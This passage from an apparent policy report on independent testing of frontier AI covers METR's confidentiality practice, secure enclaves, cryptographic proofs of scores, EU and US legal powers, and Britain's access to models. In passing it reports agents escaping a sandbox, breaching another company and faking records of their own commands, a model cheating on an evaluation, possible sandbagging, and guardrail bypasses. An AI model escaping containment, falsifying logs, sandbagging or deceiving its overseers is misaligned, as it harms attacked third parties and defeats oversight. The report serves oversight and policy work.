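- Developers, evaluators and policymakers should agree on common terms and match levels of access to the purpose of each evaluation.
- They should share standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access. Evaluators would request only what a test needs, credentials would expire automatically, and both sides would have a procedure for reporting incidents.
- They should collect data on actual incidents and use it to revise the matrix.

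Some of the proposed controls would make the mutual privacy problem worse. The study suggests logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing their query patterns to prevent theft. A developer that did this on its own systems could read the test questions.

### Confidentiality inside METR

An evaluator can make access less risky by limiting what its staff know. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. The level appears as a prefix on each document and Slack channel, so staff do not have to remember it.

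Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR staff use the codename even when everyone present knows which model it is, and they call the model's developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can generate or read the model's responses, and they work in a private copy of METR's code.

New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks. A calendar entry may show up on a meeting-room display, and a bet on a prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Saying that METR does not have access to one model can let a listener work out which one it does have access to. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

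METR's technical controls include approved devices, physical or built-in security keys for logging in, and security alerts that escalate automatically if unresolved for 12 hours. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification. This common security audit examines the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time, not how well they work over several months.

This secrecy limits what the public can learn from the people who know most about unreleased models. Staff may use only public information when commenting on developers, and outside official publications they should avoid sweeping comparisons between companies.

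### From the developer's offices to a secure enclave

The simplest technical protection is to test the model on the developer's premises, as METR and Redwood did with records at OpenAI. The weights never leave the company, and its staff can supervise. But the evaluator has to run its questions on machines the developer controls. Giving the evaluator a copy of the weights would keep the questions private but expose the weights, and Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

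A neutral intermediary could hold both sides' secrets and run the test for them. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary completely. A secure enclave, an isolated area of a computer with hardware protection, replaces much of that trust with trust in a chip:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise a genuine signature.
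2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The cloud company that owns the machine cannot read it.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The chip signs these hashes in a report called an attestation.
4. Each side compares the hashes with those of software it has inspected or otherwise trusts, and checks that the report is recent. Only then does it send its secrets, in encrypted form.

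The protection fails if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude, or if someone finds a flaw in the hardware or software. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of attack that researchers have already found. An attestation also shows only which software is running, not whether that software secretly copies the test questions to the developer.

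Each side therefore has to inspect the other's code, parts of which may be secret too. Trask and colleagues let both sides black out sections. Software then checks that the hidden sections use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, a developer could show that a hidden section contains only arithmetic without revealing how it combines thousands of operations.

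### One test, and what each party learned

Trask and colleagues used this approach to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The auditing institute AVERI supplied prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts concerned weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before.

In the procedure they describe, the two sides first agree on the test, and one of them starts and pays for the enclave. The only extra power this gives that side is the ability to switch the enclave off. Both sides check the attestation. The developer can provide a mock model so that the evaluator can write its test code without seeing the real one. Each side uploads its code and secrets, then reviews and approves what it can see of the other's code. The enclave runs the test only after both have approved. It then sends the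 results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

| Party | What it learns | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, as developer | That the test took place, the visible test code, and any results the parties agree to share | The prompts and any hidden test code |
| AVERI, as evaluator | The model's answers, which its staff decrypted and judged, and the visible model code | The weights and any hidden model code |
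| The cloud operator | That an enclave is running on its machine | Everything inside the enclave |
| The public | Whatever the parties publish | Everything else |

The actual test fell short of this design. Rebuilding Gemini's software from open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the approved-list check could not cover it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also owned the cloud service and ran the system that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google at the points where the enclave was supposed to make trust unnecessary. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. Most of them work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the enclave's privacy software. They describe the test's setup but give no safety scores for the model.

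Even so, this was a clear advance on a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic, which ran five rows of a dataset on GPT-2, whose weights were already public. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way, using private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. A government that hosts no frontier developer could therefore test a closed model without handing over its questions outright.

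Computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, a figure they take from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and say that legal agreements and code review now cause most of the delay. A year earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had run a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors in an Amazon enclave. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 a second and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Most of the difference came from the processor, since the same number of cores produced only 2.04 tokens a second without an enclave.

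Model size remains a problem. The Gemini test fitted on one NVIDIA H100, but the largest models need many chips working together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the gap between demonstrations of this technology and production systems "substantial".

### Proving a score with mathematics

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular score without trusted hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for developers' benchmark claims, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on each question and generates a proof that the committed weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score.

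The checker can verify the result without rerunning the model. The proof turns the computation into a large set of equations and tests them at random points, where a false result would almost certainly fail. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the claim is true. But the developer still runs the model and sees the questions, so a proof can protect the developer's weights but not the tester's questions. Bucknall and colleagues make this criticism of South and colleagues' proposal.

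Proofs have been too slow for most uses. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The proof costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

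Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. By default, each proof checks only one generated token, so proving a long answer would take many proofs or a looser check.

A faster method checks only a sample of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for a complete proof on Llama-2-7B, while its own method needed milliseconds. A single check may miss cheating, but repeated checks are likely to catch it. If each check had a 5% chance of catching a substituted model, 100 independent checks would catch it 99.4% of the time. Each proof reveals the weights in the sampled part, which is a drawback for closed models.

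| Prototype | Model | Reported speed or cost | Are the weights hidden from the evaluator? | Are the questions hidden from the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trask and colleagues (enclave) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% overhead, from NVIDIA's figures | Yes | Only if Google's uninspected code does not leak them |
| Schnabl and colleagues (enclave) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Yes | Yes |
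| zkLLM (proof) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds per proof | Yes | No |
| Sable (proof) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No | No |
| FlashProve (proof) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 111 tokens a second in batches | Yes | No |

At Sable's speed, proving a test of 1,000 questions with 4,096 tokens each would take one graphics processor about 26 hours and cost $64, which is affordable. Proving a single run with the 100 million tokens that AISI allows on its simulated networks would take about 26 days, even if the model were no larger than Qwen2.5-32B and long contexts took no extra time. The proof would also cover only the model's side of the run, not whether the simulated network had responded correctly.

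Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, Sable's version differed from the original on the most likely next token 13.7% of the time, and scored 81.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. A proven score therefore applies to the whole-number version, and is exact for the product only if customers use that version too.

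### What a correct run leaves open

An enclave or a proof can establish that a given model took a given test and got a given score, but an authentic score is still useless if the questions were badly chosen. Hiding the details can also make a bad result harder to notice. METR discovered GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating because it could examine individual runs, but Schnabl and colleagues' design releases only one combined result. An evaluator using an enclave should insist on taking the transcripts out, as AVERI did with the model's answers.

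The technology also cannot rule out weak elicitation. An attestation can confirm which tools and computing budget the test code gave the model, but not whether these were enough to bring out its full abilities. A model can still sandbag inside an enclave.

Attestation can help show whether the tested model is the one in use. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would prevent confusion between versions, but a dishonest developer could attach the same identifier to a different model.

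Schnabl and colleagues close this gap by running the deployed model in an enclave too. After a test, the enclave publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When a customer later starts a session, another enclave hashes the model it has loaded and stops if the result does not match the published hash. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model and its test result. The developer would have to serve customers from enclaves, which is already possible on a commercial scale for some models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose attestation policy specifies the approved model, supporting software and system prompt. The prompt matters because the same weights can behave differently under different instructions.

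Comparing hashes can't link the tested model to the deployed one when the two differ on purpose. The most informative tests of dangerous capabilities use a model without safety training, which the developer will never release. Schnabl and colleagues had a simpler version of this problem because they could test only a compressed model. They compressed it inside an enclave, which attests that the compressed model came from the original. They suggest that an enclave could attest to further training in the same way, so a developer could in principle prove that its product is the tested model plus a known round of safety training. The evaluator would still have to judge how much that training had changed the model.

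## Using legal powers to obtain results

Contracts and secure enclaves need the developer's cooperation, but a law can compel a developer to hand over evidence. Most AI laws give that power to a regulator and give auditors and foreign governments no right to the evidence. Anyone else who wants it has to find out which regulator can demand it and whether that regulator may share it.

The table compares the main laws as they stood in December 2026.

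| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Duties on model developers since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | RAISE from 1 January 2027; SB 315's audits from 2028 | Signed in September 2026; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Who must disclose what? | Developers: technical documentation, other information needed to check compliance, and serious incidents | Developers: a report on each new model and critical safety incidents. Large developers: risk assessment summaries too | Developers: critical safety incidents. New York also requires published safety frameworks | State-designated auditors: their methods, funding and governance |
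| To whom? | The European Commission's AI Office | The public, or the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public or the state | A state agency and the Legislature |
| When? | By a deadline in the request; incidents without undue delay | At release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal use every three months by default | New York: incidents within 72 hours | Once a year |
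| Who may test? | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | The law gives nobody a right to test | Illinois: annual audits from 2028 | Auditors, if a company chooses to hire them |
| What stays confidential? | Trade secrets, source code and security-sensitive information | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, whistleblower reports and redacted passages | Redacted passages; some limits on sharing internal-use assessments | Trade secrets and security details |
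| What happens on refusal? | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Large developers: up to $1 million per violation | New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Auditors can lose their designation; developers face no penalty for refusing an audit |

The proposed FRONTIER Act is not law, so it gives nobody a right to results. According to Mission Local, the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

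### Documents and model access in the EU

One of the Commission's two main ways to get evidence from the developer of a general-purpose model is to request it under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request can cover the developer's documentation and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can be fined for ignoring the request or giving incomplete or misleading answers.

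If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. It can also test a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access through an API, which lets software query the model, or through other means, including source code. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The power to test models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

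*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a fairness audit would not automatically justify a demand for the weights. On paper, these powers are much stronger than the terms that evaluators obtained from OpenAI in November.

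The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. This addresses the evaluator's side of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe, although the Commission would still need a way to check that the developer had obeyed.

The Commission, not developers, selects the outside experts, either through an open call or another procurement procedure, or by appointing members of the scientific panel directly. It has to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object that an expert lacks independence or competence but has no veto. These rules avoid the main problem with Anthropic's choice of Accenture. They could also make recruitment difficult, because many of the most experienced frontier testers gained their experience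 through agreements with developers. The regulation does not make all such ties disqualifying.

Fines are a slow way to get evidence. Before imposing one, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. For a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is a strong reason to cooperate, but a company could pay it and still withhold its records. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, which may be hard to show when the developer has refused access.

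### Model reports under the Code of Practice

The Act states developers' duties broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Its safety and security chapter covers the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. Developers that sign it agree to give the AI Office a model report, normally by the time they release the model. The report describes the model, the developer's risk assessment and safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes available reports from external evaluators.

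The AI Office therefore receives far more than the public. Signatories agree to publish summaries only if they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. A reader who has only the summary should ask the same eight questions about it as about a system card.

Signatories also agree to use qualified, independent external evaluators unless the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they search properly and cannot find suitable evaluators. The developer itself decides whether the models are similar. A small change in a model's design can greatly change what it can do, so the AI Office would need to examine the developer's comparison as carefully as the test results.

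Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

### What a small member state can learn itself

Suppose a national authority is examining a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. A local company built it on a foreign developer's frontier model. The authority can test the finished system and, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, demand the local company's documentation and test data. It cannot order the foreign developer to provide access to its model, because under the Act only the Commission can enforce model developers' duties.

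A national authority has to ask the Commission for help. If it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request explaining what it has already tried. The office then has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over model developers when the authorities need this to do their own work.

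The request for missing information will be of limited use until the EU's rules for high-risk systems apply, because national authorities will have few investigations that could justify such a request before then. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The 30-day deadline covers only information the AI Office considers relevant, so an authority should name the exact test results and conditions it needs.

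A small member state has two other advantages over a small state outside the EU. It has a seat on the AI Board, which the AI Office must consult before evaluating a model, so it should hear of the evaluation early. It can also call on experts from the scientific panel, sometimes for a fee. These experts may help more than extra documents that its own staff cannot interpret.

### What California collects under SB 53

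The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies on developers' own reports. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can publish this information in a system card. Sharing a model with a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so outside testing alone does not trigger these duties.

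SB 53 does not require the results to include the prompts, the number of attempts or the logs. It encourages developers to follow best practice in their reports but does not require it. If a developer redacts something, it has to describe the redaction and the reason as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The original should therefore still exist if an auditor disputes a redaction, but SB 53 gives the auditor no right to see it.

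Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They do this every three months by default, or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries may be the only regular information any regulator receives about models that the public never sees. But they summarize the developer's own work, and SB 53 does not let the office test the models or demand the records behind the summaries.

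The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful to an auditor. A large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. An auditor who finds such a failure can report it to the state attorney general, the only official who can sue for a penalty. In a lawsuit, the attorney general could demand internal documents under the ordinary rules of evidence. But a developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so auditors should keep dated copies of each version.

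It is difficult to tell whether anyone is enforcing these duties. In February, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that the state would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

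### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, but California officials concluded that SB 53 had not required a report. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of critical safety incident:

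- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

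Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the breach, which left deception as the only plausible ground. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, consider each part of that definition and find it uncertain whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to solve their task. The exclusion for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had not designed the test to elicit deception. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the breach caused limited damage and came nowhere near causing mass injury.

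KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion. METR later found that some agents had faked records of their own commands, which strengthens the case for deception but does not settle whether catastrophic risk had increased.

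A report would have told the state little anyway. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what the prompts encouraged, and how long OpenAI took to notice. They point out that a regulator often needs such details to decide whether deception took place, so requiring proof of deception before a report is due defeats much of the report's purpose. They would also require reports of unexpected behaviour and serious security failures before anyone is hurt.

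OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August for a stronger version. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the proposal, which would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would be much closer to the facts of the breach. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but the law has a gap whatever OpenAI's motives are.

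### Laws that create auditors

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits of leading developers' safety practices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 dropped the requirement, and the two laws on auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026 did not restore it.

Under SB 813, the state can designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Its Government Operations Agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028, taking technical skill and conflicts of interest into account. Auditors can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to hire one. Each designated auditor must report annually on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what its audits found. A foreign government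 could use these reports to decide whether to trust an auditor, but not to determine whether a particular model is safe.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, opposed the bill as premature, arguing that audit methods were still developing and that California should rely on international standards. It also objected to a provision that makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, because companies might feel compelled to buy audits to protect themselves. That pressure could be the law's main practical effect on developers, and people who want more outside testing may see it as an advantage. The objection that audit methods are still developing is stronger, since a state designation could give weak auditors undeserved credibility.

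The companion law, AB 1405, concerns the registration of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that it became law on 9 September. A March version, collected in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also included rules on conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure, though legislators may have revised them since. Registration can help a developer or ministry choose an auditor, but it does not give the auditor access to a model.

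New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, so the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts there. New York's reporting deadline is shorter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one had occurred. Illinois's SB 315 differs more because it requires annual audits from 2028. How much those audits reveal will depend on the access auditors get and on who can read their reports.

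### Voluntary review by the federal government

President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of certain high-risk models to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes the order as following voluntary promises by seven companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

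Review is currently voluntary. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such agreements can give officials early access to models that no state law would let them test. The agreements can also change quickly and without public debate, and a developer can refuse.

In August, officials told a small group of companies that the administration would not publish its new framework for these reviews, Semafor reported. Companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If a developer announces that its model has passed federal review, outsiders without the framework cannot tell which tests it passed or what would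 have counted as failure.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is public but has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI quoted the accord when it announced its November agreements. An auditor can also quote it when asking for access, but cannot go to court if a company refuses. The accord gives foreign governments no right to see the auditor's findings.

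Federal action could also weaken the state laws. Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, and California can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict. A company that followed the federal rules might then report nothing directly to California.

### Evidence that a regulator cannot pass on

These regimes differ in strength, but none guarantees that evidence a regulator receives will reach an independent auditor or a foreign government. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public records law. The state may send incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list auditors or foreign governments as recipients. This sharing provision does not cover internal-use summaries, which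 state officials can see only if they have a specific need to know.

The EU's appointed experts can see secret material, but they work for the Commission and have to keep it confidential. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with authorities outside the EU with which they have a confidentiality agreement. A smaller state outside the EU would therefore have to negotiate one before a crisis, and even then the EU could decline to share.

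There are good reasons for this secrecy. A regulator that holds details of unreleased models is an attractive target for spies and criminals, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. California's legislature justified its exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. Early reports can also be wrong, and publishing an accusation may harm a company that did nothing illegal. If developers expected every internal assessment to become public, they might write less down. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that developers have an incentive to skip or weaken risk assessments when only a completed assessment triggers a duty to report.

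A state emergency office may not have the staff to judge a complex evaluation, and confidentiality can keep the evidence from outside experts who could. Arnold and Llerena found that outside experts had been invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face breach, and most of them did not work for a government. Confidentiality can also keep the evidence from other countries, which may face the same danger from the same model. It also protects regulators from criticism, because outsiders cannot tell whether an agency ignored a warning.

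These reasons justify withholding parts of a report, such as an unproven accusation, but California's exemption covers the whole report, whatever it contains. From 2027 the public will get only an annual, anonymised summary of incidents. That summary may show how often incidents occur, but it will not help another government decide whether to block a particular model.

The EU has a more precise procedure for cases that could end in a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every redaction. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a chance to object.

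In those cases, outside lawyers and technical experts acting for the accused developer can normally read the full documents in the file if they agree not to share the contents, even with the developer's own staff. Regulators could offer similar terms to accredited auditors and foreign testing institutes. The EU regulation does not extend access to them, but it shows that a regulator can let outsiders examine a document without publishing it.

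Until regulators do so, the developer may be the easiest source. SB 53 limits what California can share but does not stop a developer from giving others a copy of its own report. An auditor can make those copies a condition of its contract, and a government can do the same when it buys AI services. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose licence would have forbidden any "test or review" of the product if last-minute negotiations had not removed the restriction. US federal agencies must ensure that their contracts let them test high-stakes systems. A ministry in a smaller state can insist on the same right and ask for the developer's regulatory filings before it signs.

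## How a state without its own access can get results

A contract can give a ministry the right to test what it buys, but governments also need to know about models they have not bought, including some that may not be on sale yet. Most governments cannot order a foreign developer to provide anything, so they have to persuade the developer, learn from someone who already has results, or run tests that are open to anyone.

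A government that asks for "access" to a model may want to use it to find and repair flaws in its own networks, to test it, or only to receive the results of someone else's tests. Testing the model means choosing the tasks, controlling the conditions and keeping the records. A central bank that scans its payment system with a new model learns where its own software is weak, but not how often the model would succeed in attacking a defended network. A full test report might include that success rate, but the bank could not use the report to repair its software.

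### Six routes compared

| Route | Cost | Delay | Who can withdraw it | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a developer | Specialist staff and secure systems | Long to set up, then short for each model | The developer or its host government | Models and records the developer keeps back |
| Information from an ally | Little money, but a duty of confidentiality | Until the ally has tested the model and cleared the results for sharing | The ally, or a developer that restricts sharing | Anything the ally did not test, such as threats to the recipient's own systems |
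| Access through a regional body | Contributions, and some control over priorities | Time for members to agree, plus testing | The developer if access is voluntary; the body for sharing with members | Whatever confidentiality rules keep inside the body |
| Own tests of released or open-weight models | Staff and computing | Starts at release; open-weight models trail closed ones by months | For closed models, the developer or host government; for downloaded weights, nobody | What closed models can do without safeguards; unreleased models |
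| Conditions on procurement or market entry | Fewer or dearer suppliers | Until the next contract or a new law | The developer, by declining to sell | Models the developer does not offer there |
| Bargaining with computing capacity or other assets | Large investments | Often years | Either party, or a host state that controls exports | Whatever the bargain leaves out |

Britain, which The Indian Express describes as home to no major AI developer, has relied mainly on agreements with developers, and in 2026 it learned how secure those agreements were.

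### Britain's agreements with developers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that giving it that power would take legislation. Developers cooperate partly because AISI helps them find weaknesses in their safeguards.

This worked well for the first half of the year. UK ministers wrote to business leaders on 15 April, about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that AISI's tests had found a substantial increase in the ability to attack computer systems.

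AISI also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June. (Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stronger safeguards.) Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister confirmed the testing to the House of Lords on 16 June. One peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' guardrails, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this, and replied that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators on what to do. Britain could use its early access to prepare for the release but had no power to stop it.

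By then the US government had already cut off both models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from five US senators, sets out the sequence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those working in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone within hours. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later descriptions called only a narrow jailbreak. It let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that, in the meantime, security specialists had published an open letter arguing that the restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage, since other models had similar abilities.

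Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing of a model. According to tbreak, Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and was coordinating with the US government to include more partners in the US and abroad.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee. In a passage of his letter quoted by ITPro, he wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access" to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Byrne was already pressing AISI for a meeting his committee had requested in July. His letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), does not mention Mythos.

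The White House's role is less certain because the evidence for it comes from unnamed people. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House and Anthropic did not immediately reply.

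Mint suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to comply with this request. That is possible, but Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before Politico's story, and none of these accounts gives a date for the request. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Anthropic gave no explanation.

The US official's main reason was that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. This is a serious argument, since a model that finds unknown flaws endangers everyone who has not yet repaired them, and each additional holder could leak it. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so an American head start leaves them exposed for longer unless Washington shares the flaws it finds.

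The official also said of the developers that "they're American companies and this has been our policy" with every new frontier model. If so, AISI's earlier pre-release tests must have taken place after US reviews or under an exemption. British officials, however, told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 pointed to a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies, ITPro reported.

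Even a routine rule that the US goes first could leave Britain little time to test a model before release. President Trump's executive order of June asks developers to give US agencies 30 days for pre-release testing, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). If the agencies used all 30 days and partners had to wait until they finished, AISI would not get the model until the day of its release.

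Britain did not publicly criticise the request. The government said in a statement that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that AISI was still working closely with Washington and the companies. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations that week, presenting Britain as an honest broker on AI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described private British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

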